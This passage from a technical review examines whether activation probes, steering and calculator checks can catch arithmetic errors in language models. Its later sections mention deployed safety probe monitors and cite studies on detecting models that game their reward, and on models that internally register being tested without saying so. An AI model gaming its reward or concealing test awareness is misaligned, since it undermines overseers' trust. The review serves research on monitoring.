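When Sun and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the correct digit, all but the linear probe again exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in the deep layers. They also built five error detectors. Three use a pair of separately trained probes, one for the model's digit and one for the correct digit, and report an error if the two predictions differ. The fourth trains two circular probes together and converts the difference between their angles into a probability that the answer is right. The fifth is a single neural network trained only on the labels "right" and "wrong".

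All five detectors performed close to chance in the early layers, and most exceeded 90 per cent in the late ones. The best detector reached 95.4 per cent. The best result was 94.6 per cent without worked examples in the prompt and 95.8 per cent with one. Results were similar when the researchers mixed in subtractions, used numbers up to 99,999, or switched to Phi-3 Mini.

The single network detects wrong answers without having to output a digit, so its success is not evidence that the activations contain the correct digit.

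The detectors read the vector before the software picks the next token. A monitor could therefore block the answer before the model writes any of it, although most of the forward pass has already run by then.

Part of the accuracy may come from recognizing hard sums. In the tests by Baeumel and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B got the hundreds digit wrong in 25 to 32 per cent of sums whose tens digits add up to 9, but in only 1 to 4 per cent of the others. At those rates, a rule that flags every sum whose tens digits add up to 9, without using the model's activations, would be right about 77 per cent of the time on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

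Sun and colleagues' detectors do clearly better than 77 per cent, so they probably pick up something about the particular attempt. But 77 per cent is a fairer baseline than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A test using only sums whose tens digits add up to 9 would show how well a detector separates the hard sums the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

### From bare sums to word problems

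Sun and colleagues next used GSM8K word problems that require only addition, replacing the numbers with random ones from 100 to 999. In one problem, Sarah buys 771, 611 and 505 pounds of different flours and already has 758 pounds at home. The total is 2,645 pounds, but Gemma 2 2B answered 2,745.

The model had to write each step as an equation in a fixed format, and the probes again read the activations at the equals sign. The researchers took the first wrong equation from each response, or the first equation if none were wrong. This gave them 685 steps, roughly half of them wrong.

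Probes trained on these steps read the model's next digit about as accurately as before, except for the circular probe, whose accuracy fell to around 85 per cent. Probes for the correct digit were between 80 and 90 per cent accurate at the best layers, and the error detectors reached the same range. Sun and colleagues think the surrounding text adds noise to the activations.

Without further training, the detectors trained on bare sums were about 85 per cent accurate on the word problems, nearly as good as detectors trained on the word problems themselves. The model must therefore represent the relevant information in a similar way in both settings, and a developer would not need a new detector for every kind of text. However, the best detector was only 72 per cent accurate on steps that the model wrote in its own words.

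### Whether the probe does the sum itself

The probe for the correct digit was trained on 560 sums labelled with their true first digits, and it could have learned to add the numbers itself. If so, it would output the right digit whether or not the model had computed it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether neural-network probes could add the operands themselves, using layer 5, where probes could already read them. If a probe could add, they argue, it should also be able to report the correct sum at that layer. Probes could do this only in deep layers, so the researchers conclude that those layers must contain something beyond the operands. This argument assumes that probes can read the operands at layer 5 well enough to add them, and that a probe capable of adding them would have learned to do so there.

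The evidence for the first premise is good. If the probes' errors on the hundreds and tens digits are independent, the probes read all four digits correctly in about 82 per cent of sums. A probe that could add should do well with readings this accurate.

The second premise is weaker. Sun and colleagues trained a separate network for each operand digit. To find the first digit of the sum, a single network would have to read at least four digits and work out the carry, and 560 examples may be too few to learn this from the activations at layer 5. In deep layers the model has already done part of this computation, so the same network might be able to do the rest.

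Suppose that when Gemma computes 246 + 155, its deep layers hold the sum of the hundreds digits, 2 + 1 = 3, and an imprecise signal that there may be a carry. Gemma then writes 3 as the hundreds digit. A probe trained on correct answers could give the carry signal more weight and output the correct digit, 4. In that case, the probe would have completed the step that Gemma got wrong, and the activations would not have contained the finished correct answer.

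The circular probe's success weakens the objection somewhat. This probe forms two weighted sums of the activations and converts them to an angle, so any calculation it does must be very simple, and it can't do the multiplications needed to add two angles. Yet it reads the correct digit about as well as the neural network does.

### Correct results behind wrong answers

The month questions in *Arithmetic in the Wild* provide a stronger test, because the model itself has to use the result. Llama 3.1 8B first computes an ordinary sum and then converts it into a month. To find the month that is twenty months after October, for example, it has to convert the sum, 30, into June. When the sum is above 24, it gets only 31 per cent of the questions right.

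When Feucht and colleagues moved results from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions, even for questions like this one that it had answered wrongly. That figure seems to count answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

Feucht and colleagues located the relevant part of the vector using only prompts that the model answers correctly. The model's later layers then turned the copied activations into a number, so no probe had to learn addition from labelled errors. Those layers could in principle have finished the addition themselves, but the starting month can mostly no longer be swapped after layer 18, so there would be little left for them to add.

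In these questions, the model usually adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into a month, so the activations contain the correct sum. A monitor could read 30, convert it to June and compare that with the month the model writes. Gemma's mistakes on three-digit sums arise in the addition itself, so the activations may not contain a complete, correct sum for a monitor to read.

Štefánik and colleagues looked for correct results behind wrong answers in all four basic operations. They gave Llama 3.2 3B prompts such as "The result of 12 × 7 is" and trained a sinusoidal probe at each layer to read the correct result. They counted the result as found if the probe of at least one layer reported it:

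| Operation | Model's accuracy | Correct result found when the model was wrong | Correct result not found when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | – | 1.4% |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 5.9% |

The percentages in the third column are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. For subtraction, the 56.8 per cent refers to only 0.2 per cent of the problems. For roughly a quarter of the wrong multiplication answers, the correct result was present in some layer.

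Accepting a hit in any layer is lenient. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and if a probe in each reported the right number 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be right 57 per cent of the time. Probes in neighbouring layers are far from independent, but the calculation shows how occasional lucky hits can produce a high overall success rate. A monitor would also need a way to select the layer without access to the right result, which these figures don't provide.

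The division results are hard to interpret. If the quotients were mostly small whole numbers, as they are for randomly chosen operands, a probe could often be right by chance. The model may also compute the quotient but fail to write it in the expected form. Štefánik and colleagues found that removing one layer cut division errors by 27 to 64 per cent. Such a crude change would be unlikely to help so much if the model couldn't divide.

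*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) also found correct values earlier in a chain of thought. When Llama 3.2 3B got a multi-step arithmetic problem wrong, a probe had often decoded the correct value from its activations at an earlier point in the text. The reason for the mistakes remained unclear, but the probe could be used to trace how a wrong value spread to later steps.

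Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, also used the model itself to interpret its activations. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems with a chain of thought and saved the activations at every token in three late layers. They then asked for only the answer to each problem, inserting one saved vector at a time at the end of the prompt. On one multi-step arithmetic problem, the model answered −40 directly and 80 after a chain of thought, but inserting some of the vectors from that chain led it to the correct answer, 48.

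Across 25 tasks, 17 per cent of the vectors from Llama and 28 per cent of those from Qwen produced the correct answer. Many of the tasks have only a few possible answers, so some of these successes must be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the successes in multi-step arithmetic, where Llama's direct answers were right only 0.4 per cent of the time.

A vector can succeed without containing the final answer, because the second run still includes the question and an intermediate result from the chain may be enough to finish the problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas also needed the correct answer to tell which vectors had worked.

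A linear probe could predict from the vector alone whether it would be successful. On Llama's multi-step arithmetic, the probe gave a randomly chosen successful vector a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 88 per cent of the time. A monitor could perhaps insert the highest-scoring vectors and compare the resulting answer with the one the model wrote. This would be a different kind of detector from the one for Gemma and would require extra runs of the model. Probes trained on arithmetic tasks were only slightly better than guessing on other kinds of reasoning.

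### Asking again

When a detector flags an error, the simplest response is to have the model try again. Sun and colleagues tested this on the 685 word-problem steps, using the single neural network at layer 25 that was trained only on bare sums. This time, the network checked the whole result instead of just its first digit. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were real errors and 22 were false alarms.

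These counts suggest that the detector missed many errors. If about half of the 685 steps were wrong, 178 is only around half of the errors, fewer than one would expect from a detector with 85 per cent accuracy. The stricter criterion may explain part of the difference, because the detector had learned to detect only errors in the first digit.

After each alarm, the researchers added a short message and had the model redo the equation. With the message "That step looks suspicious", Gemma 2 2B corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors, or 11.8 per cent. A message saying the step was incorrect worked equally well. The model corrected 16 errors after a message saying the step was definitely wrong, and 11 after one promising to work out the sum step by step. In the 22 flagged steps that were already right, the model nearly always repeated its answer. It changed a right answer to a wrong one only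 once, after the "definitely wrong" message.

The low success rate is not surprising, since a second attempt by the same model is not an independent check. The low rate also suggests that the model cannot easily use the information that a probe uses to find the correct digit. The warning would still be valuable if a calculator or a person then took over.

### Steering towards the correct answer

Another way to repair an error is to change the activations directly. For each number, Štefánik and colleagues constructed a vector that their probe read as that number. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they moved its activations part of the way towards the vector for the correct one:

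new activation = α · *h* + (1 − α) · e(*y*),

where *h* is the original activation, e(*y*) is the vector for the correct result *y*, and α determines how much of the original remains. In tests on three models, this corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors. The researchers reported the best value of α for each layer and operation, so these are best cases.

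The method shows that the models' later layers use the information that the probe reads, at least in some cases. It is not a practical way to obtain the correct result, because it requires that result in advance.

Mehrafarin and Konstas obtained a larger improvement, with the same limitation. For each question, they averaged the vectors that had led to the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then rotated the last vector of the prompt towards the resulting vector, which raised Llama's accuracy over all 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent. An ordinary chain of thought reached 69 per cent. When they used one average direction for all questions of a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent. The useful directions are therefore specific to each question, and there is no sign of a general direction for "correct" that would work without an answer key.

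Sign errors allow a test without an answer key because there are only two possible signs. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. In one determinant, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote a minus where a plus belonged. It did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and answered 323 instead of 83.

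The researchers replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured how strongly the model favoured that sign over the right one at each layer. This preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70 to 100 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and task. Correct signs usually emerged just as late, and the same layers produced both.

Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a direction associated with the minus sign at those layers. On held-out errors, this changed the written minus into a plus in 4 to 93 per cent of cases. Phi-4 had the lowest rates, although its sign errors were as easy to locate as any other model's. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and its preference for the wrong sign is much stronger.

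The same change also made correct answers wrong. When Llama 3.3 70B computed determinants, the change altered 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents a minus sign, whether that sign is right or wrong. Copying average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones corrected almost no errors.

An error detector would need some difference in the activations between wrong and correct minus signs. Agarwal and colleagues did not find one in the direction they studied, and they leave open whether another direction contains it. Their result doesn't contradict that of Sun and colleagues, who trained a detector on right and wrong sums, because Agarwal and colleagues did not train one on signs. Still, a monitor may not be able to recognize an error at the location where the model writes it.

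### Errors in setting up the problem

A detector for calculation errors shouldn't be expected to flag 15 × 53 = 795, because the multiplication is correct even if 53 is a weight in pounds that should have been in kilograms. Detecting a set-up error like this requires information about what the model is going to compute.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for such information in a small GPT-2-style model. They trained it from scratch on artificial word problems about, for example, the number of backpacks in a school. The problems contain many quantities that depend on one another, and the hard part is choosing what to compute and in which order. To keep the arithmetic easy, all results are remainders after division by 23.

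For example, a problem might state that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and ask for Y. A good solution computes X and then Y. Computing E would be unnecessary, and computing Y before X would be a mistake, because Y depends on X.

To test what the model represents about a quantity, the researchers cut off the text at a chosen point and added the quantity's name. They then used nearly linear probes on the last layer to predict whether the quantity was necessary for the answer and whether it was ready to be computed. On ordinary problems, the probes for both properties were usually about 99 per cent accurate.

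A probe could read the model's plan before the model wrote its first step. When the model later computed an unnecessary quantity, the probe had marked that quantity as necessary in advance in about half to five sixths of cases, depending on the set of problems. Ye and colleagues conclude that some mistakes are detectable before the model starts its solution. However, they measured this in solutions that reached the correct answer, so these mistakes added extra steps but did not produce a wrong figure.

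In solutions that went wrong, the researchers used probes at each step and examined the first wrong quantity, which the model had often tried to compute before the quantity was ready. The probe correctly classified it as "not ready" in only 57 to 77 per cent of these cases, far below its usual accuracy. In the rest, the activations represented the quantity as ready. Ye and colleagues therefore trace many mistakes to a wrong internal plan rather than to chance in picking the next token.

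A follow-up, Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), interprets a similar figure in the opposite way. Right after the model names a quantity that it can't compute yet, the probe detects the problem about 60 per cent of the time. The follow-up takes this as evidence that error detection is nearly present in the model already. The two interpretations are compatible. A monitor using this probe could catch around 60 per cent of such mistakes before the model writes the calculation, but it would miss the rest because the activations contain the same mistake as the text.

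The small model was trained only on these problems, and its mistakes concern the order of steps. Choosing a wrong formula or confusing pounds with kilograms is different because it may not break any rule stated in the text.

A later test on real mathematics was less encouraging. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using hard problems. A probe on the activations ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 81 per cent of the time, but a classifier using only features of the written text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, did so 77 to 78 per cent of the time. No single probe located the step at which a solution became unrecoverable more accurately than a rule based on the solution's length.

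## Why detectors that work in experiments may fail as monitors in use

If a model rarely makes mistakes, most of an error detector's alarms could be false, even if the detector catches 90 per cent of the model's wrong figures and wrongly flags only 10 per cent of its correct ones. The best detectors for Gemma 2 2B did better than this in tests.

### Rare errors and false alarms

If 1 per cent of 10,000 figures are wrong, the detector catches 90 of the 100 errors. It also raises a false alarm on a tenth of the 9,900 correct figures, which makes 990. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are real, so its precision is 8.3 per cent. In general,

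precision = *c* · *p* / (*c* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of figures that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong figures that the detector catches, and *f* the share of correct figures that set off a false alarm. The table shows the results for 10,000 figures when *c* is 90 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent:

| Wrong figures | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
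| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

The first row corresponds to a balanced test set, like the one Sun and colleagues used. Such a set can fairly test whether the activations contain a signal, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in ordinary use.

The study's best detector was right 95.4 per cent of the time on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. But Gemma's actual error rate is 1.04 per cent. At that rate, if the detector is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, only about 18 per cent of the answers it flags would be wrong.

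The same applies to the word problems. There, 178 of the detector's 200 alarms correctly flagged a wrong step, a precision of 89 per cent, but about half the steps in the test were wrong. In the model's ordinary responses, 5.9 per cent of the correctly formatted steps were wrong. At that rate, the detector's precision would be about 34 per cent.

### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The next table shows this trade-off for the detector above when 1 per cent of 10,000 figures are wrong. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width:

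| Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4,023 | 2.4% |
| 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 59 | 99 | 37% |
| 30 | 10 | 75% |

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The detector in the table would score 96.5 per cent, but it reaches a precision of 75 per cent only at a threshold that misses 70 per cent of the errors.

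Sun and colleagues' test set is too small to show how their detectors behave at high thresholds. It has 240 sums, about half of them answered correctly. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would have a 30 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 120 correct answers.

The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of detector mistake does. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds that minimized a weighted sum of the probes' mistakes, and gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests. A monitor for drug dose calculations should probably give more weight to missed arithmetic errors.

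### First digits, simple operations and small models

For three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, checking the first digit is enough because nearly every error changes it. In longer numbers, the first wrong digit can come later, as when GPT-5.2 answered 10,314 instead of 10,414. A monitor for longer numbers would have to check every token of the answer, and each check could raise a false alarm.

If each check has a false alarm rate *f* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

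1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a detector has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8 per cent for an eight-digit answer checked digit by digit, and about 40 per cent for a document with 50 checked figures.

Sun and colleagues tested addition and some subtraction, but not multiplication or division. A detector trained on addition may not work for multiplication or division. Even addition and subtraction rely on largely different neurons in Llama 3 8B, and carries explain little about multiplication errors.

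Both models tested are small, and larger models may make too few mistakes to train a detector on. Collecting 400 wrong answers from Gemma 2 2B takes about 38,000 random three-digit sums. Collecting as many from a model that errs once in 10,000 calculations would take about 4 million. Developers could give the model harder problems, but the resulting errors might differ from those in ordinary use.

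### From equations to prose

Gemma followed the required equation format in only 83 per cent of steps, so a monitor triggered by equations would not check the rest. It would also miss mistakes that aren't arithmetic. Although 94.1 per cent of the formatted steps were correct, the model solved only 29.6 per cent of the problems. Most of its wrong answers must therefore have other causes, such as formatting failures or errors in setting up the problem.

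When Gemma wrote its steps freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72 per cent. If the detector is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and Gemma gets 1 per cent of answers wrong, only about one alarm in 40 would be real. Probes could still read the digit Gemma was about to write with 87 per cent accuracy, but the correct digit with only 69 per cent. So the detectors seem to lose accuracy mainly because the correct answer is harder to read.

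Free text also makes it harder to know where to look. Sun and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, find the operands and results in the finished responses. A live monitor could wait until the model produces a digit and then inspect the vector from just before it, but it would still have to distinguish calculated results from dates, page numbers and figures copied from the prompt.

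The text used for training affects how well a probe transfers. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to read the values of numbers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Probes trained on templated sums worked on other such sums but poorly on natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked well on both. These probes don't detect errors, so this is only indirect evidence about error detectors. Sun and colleagues' detectors did transfer from bare sums to word problems, perhaps because the equations had the same form in both.

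### One wrong figure in a long document

Length is a problem even for well-funded monitoring projects. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. One reason is that a simple probe averages its score over all *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) · Σ *w* · *x*(*j*),

where *x*(*j*) is the activation vector at token *j* and *w* the probe's list of weights. If only one token in 1,000 shows a sign of trouble, the average reduces that signal to a thousandth of its size.

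An alternative probe design called MultiMax keeps only the highest score across all tokens for each of several learned directions. It worked better on long inputs without being trained on them, and such training would have taken more than ten times the resources. To handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns, the probes also needed varied training data.

A detector that checks one position per figure avoids this dilution, but it may still miss an error that develops over several steps. The probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested were also weak on such errors.

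### Correctness looks different in different tasks

Researchers have tested general correctness probes on a wider range of tasks than arithmetic detectors. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They recorded the activations at the end of each question and averaged them separately for questions the model got right and wrong. The difference between the averages gives a direction *w*, and the probe scores a new vector *h* by its position along it:

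*w* = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

score = (*h* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other material. The table shows the AUROC in per cent:

| Model | Trivia | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 86 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 | 84 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76 | 84 | 60 |
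| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 74 | 85 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 78 | 58 |
| Ministral 8B | 73 | 84 | 58 |

A probe trained without any arithmetic can evidently help predict mistakes on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?". It may only be detecting harder questions, such as those with larger numbers. On word problems it performs close to chance, even for the largest model. Probes trained on word problems did reasonably well on them, so the activations contain a usable signal for these problems, but in a different direction.

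On simple arithmetic, asking the model for its confidence worked better than the probe only for Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 91 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the probe. For the other five models, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 50 to 62 per cent. On word problems, stated confidence beat the probe for both Llama models, but its AUROC was at most 60 per cent.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets, using activations from the end of the finished answer, and compared the probes' directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on one factual quiz worked on the others, but probes trained on biology or mathematics did not transfer well. Probes with more similar directions transferred better (correlation 0.59).

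"Orthogonal" somewhat overstates the result. Azizian and colleagues count a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would usually be much closer to 90. The correlation also leaves about two thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained. Even so, a probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh. When they included the seventh in training, the combined probe was only slightly worse than a specialized one.

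*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training probes on several datasets. Probes trained on one set of factual questions had an AUROC of 39 to 66 per cent on three other sets. Training on several sets together raised this by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points in older GPT-2 models. All these datasets test knowledge, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on other tasks would work on arithmetic.

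Transfer to new datasets also varies between models, so a developer can't assume that a detector that transfers well in one model will do so in another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for a Llama model kept 81 per cent of their advantage over always guessing the most common label when tested on new datasets. Probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse on average than this guess.

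Some probes may rely on a shortcut that works only on the test data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that the length of a programming task alone predicts better than chance whether a model will solve it. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the length. To prevent this, the study fitted a straight line relating each component of the activation vector to prompt length, then subtracted the fitted values. An arithmetic detector needs similar controls for the number of digits and carries, or it may flag every long sum.

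### What could make detectors more general

Models' representation of numbers seems to be more uniform than the signal for whether an answer is correct. Llama, Phi and OLMo models use the same main frequencies in their number embeddings, so a probe design that works for one model has a good chance of working for another. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the one left out. In six models, these probes read numbers with nearly 100 per cent accuracy at the intermediate layers, so a monitor may not need exactly the right layer.

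This suggests building a detector from two number probes, one for the model's answer and one for the correct answer, instead of training it to recognize correctness in general. But in Sun and colleagues' test on free text, detectors that compared two separately trained probes were only 61 to 70 per cent accurate, compared with 72 per cent for the single network trained on right and wrong answers.

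Arithmetic also has an advantage over most other tasks because ordinary software can label any number of training examples. A developer could therefore train a detector on examples with varied operations, number lengths and surrounding text. Nobody has yet shown how well such a detector would work, but the results on joint training make it worth trying.

### Access, upkeep and cost

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could add a detector, but a customer who receives only text from a commercial model would depend on the provider to add one. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a partial solution, a separate model based on Qwen3 8B that learns from other models' past answers to predict whether a new answer is correct. It needs no activations and works for models it has not seen in training, but it too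 transfers less well to new datasets.

A detector also has to be kept up to date with the model it monitors. Two models can use the same frequencies for numbers but place them along different directions, so the weights of a probe trained on one model won't work on another. Even fine-tuning the same model can change the activations a detector relies on, as it did when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on questions about months. A developer would have to test the detector after every update and probably retrain it after most.

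Retraining a probe takes little computing time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained each probe in less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, and as few as 160 examples gave solid results on trivia. Sun and colleagues needed at most an hour on one graphics card. Collecting the data takes longer. Generating the word-problem responses for Sun and colleagues' experiments took 90 hours on such a card, and collecting enough examples of rarer errors would take longer still.

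Running a probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a linear probe multiplies each of 3,584 activation values by a weight, while a forward pass takes roughly 7 billion multiplications per token. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify the same requests.

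### What to do after an alarm

Low precision is acceptable if alarms are quick to check. In the example with 1 per cent errors, a person who takes two minutes per figure would need 36 hours to check the 1,080 alarms, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000 figures. They would find 90 of the 100 errors and miss the 10 among the 8,920 unchecked figures. Each error would still take 24 minutes on average to find, and users may lose patience when 11 out of 12 alarms are false.

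An automatic second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 1,080 flagged figures, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would flag 81 real errors and 99 correct figures. Precision would rise from 8.3 to 45 per cent. Two probes that read the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

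Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model. Their system accepts requests with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent on about 8 per cent of requests, it made fewer errors than either method alone, although the difference is uncertain.

Having the original model try again is less promising, since Gemma corrected at most 11.8 per cent of its flagged errors. Ideally, a monitor would recognize which errors the model can fix. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a signal that predicts this on trivia questions and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the direction that predicts successful correction on one task doesn't predict it on the other, so a monitor would probably need separate training to recognize correctable arithmetic errors.

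### Monitors already in production

Developers already use activation probes in commercial models, though mainly to detect misuse. Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini, based partly on work by Kramár and colleagues. Anthropic's production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), first checks exchanges with a linear probe, then passes suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier.

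*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects figures on such screening. An earlier Anthropic system, which didn't use a probe as its first stage, added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic estimates that its newer system, which does, adds about 1 per cent. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

An arithmetic monitor with that false alarm rate that caught 90 per cent of errors would have a precision of about 95 per cent, even if only 1 per cent of figures were wrong. However, the low rate is for the whole system, not the probe alone. A calculation error may also affect a single digit, whereas a dangerous request may leave traces throughout a conversation.

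Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model games its task to earn a reward. The company reports a clear internal signal for this behaviour, but a model that miscalculates may have no internal sign of doing anything wrong.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly. The same concern applies to arithmetic, because readers cannot check the intermediate steps of a calculation that the model never writes down.

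In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that every detail of the description is true, and a monitor for arithmetic would need exact digits.

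## Recomputing a number with an external tool

Ordinary software can check a calculation without access to the model's activations. If a model writes 15 × 24 = 350, a calculator returns 360, and the mismatch proves the error instead of just making it likely. However, the check verifies only the value of the expression, not whether the expression answers the question. For example, a calculator returns 795 for 15 × 53 even if the 53 is a weight in pounds and the formula calls for kilograms.

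### Delegated calculation and independent recomputation

In delegated calculation, the model writes an expression or a program, software runs it, and the model continues from the result. In independent recomputation, the model first writes a figure by any method, then separate software recalculates it and compares the two. Delegation can prevent calculation errors, but the model still determines when the tool runs, what it computes and which number appears in the answer. Independent recomputation can remove the model's control over all three.

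Delegating calculations to an external tool became popular with program-aided reasoning. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's Codex translated word problems into Python programs, which an interpreter then ran. On GSM8K, this beat Google's much larger PaLM 540B, which wrote out its reasoning in prose, by 15 percentage points. Program of Thoughts, published the same year, took a similar approach. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the main difference is that Program of Thoughts used prompts specific to each test, while PAL's were generic.

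Independent recomputation is older than language models. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools for checking published research. Statcheck recalculated about 250,000 p-values from the statistics printed beside them and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The GRIM test finds averages that are impossible for the stated number of people. For example, if 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so it cannot be 3.45.

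### Accuracy with and without code

Delegation helps more when the arithmetic is harder. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, built word problems with two to six operations on numbers of three to six digits. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3 8B to solve word problems in prose, in Python and in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. On 500 problems with six-digit numbers, the prose version got 38.4 per cent right, the Python version 95.0 per cent and the Lean version 94.6 per cent. As the number of operations rose from two to six, accuracy in prose fell from 69 to 11 per cent, while accuracy in Python and Lean stayed at 86 per cent or above.

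Larger models improved too, without fine-tuning. With one worked example in the prompt, writing Lean programs raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 89 to 98 per cent and Qwen3.5 27B's from 71 to 97 per cent. Liu and Ran switched off the models' extended thinking, so the gain would probably be smaller for a model that reasons at length before answering.

Other tests show smaller gains, or none:

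- *SciDA* (2025) reports that a code interpreter raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on scientific problems from 30.2 to 40.2.
- *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found only modest gains from code on 436 problems.
- On one of Liu and Ran's outside tests, Qwen3 8B did worse with Lean (80.7 per cent) than in prose (85.7 per cent). About 11 per cent of its Lean outputs failed to run, which is more than enough to explain the difference.
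- In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Gemini 3 scored 11.49 per cent lower with tools than without, which the study attributes to the extra text that needless calls add to the prompt.

A rough formula accounts for much of this variation. Suppose a model sets up a problem correctly with probability *s* and then calculates correctly with probability *c*. Without a tool, its accuracy is *s* · *c*. With a tool that always works, it is *s*, so the gain is

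*s* · (1 − *c*).

For Qwen3 8B on the six-digit problems, *s* is about 0.95 and *c* about 0.40, so recomputing with a tool could help a great deal. A model that rarely miscalculates or usually sets the problem up wrongly would gain little.

### Whether the model calls the tool

A calculator can't help if the model doesn't use it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem ten times without a calculator. If it failed at least once, the researchers counted the calculator as necessary for that model. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model called it. The table follows from their counts:

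| Model | Problems needing the calculator | Skipped when necessary | Called when unnecessary |
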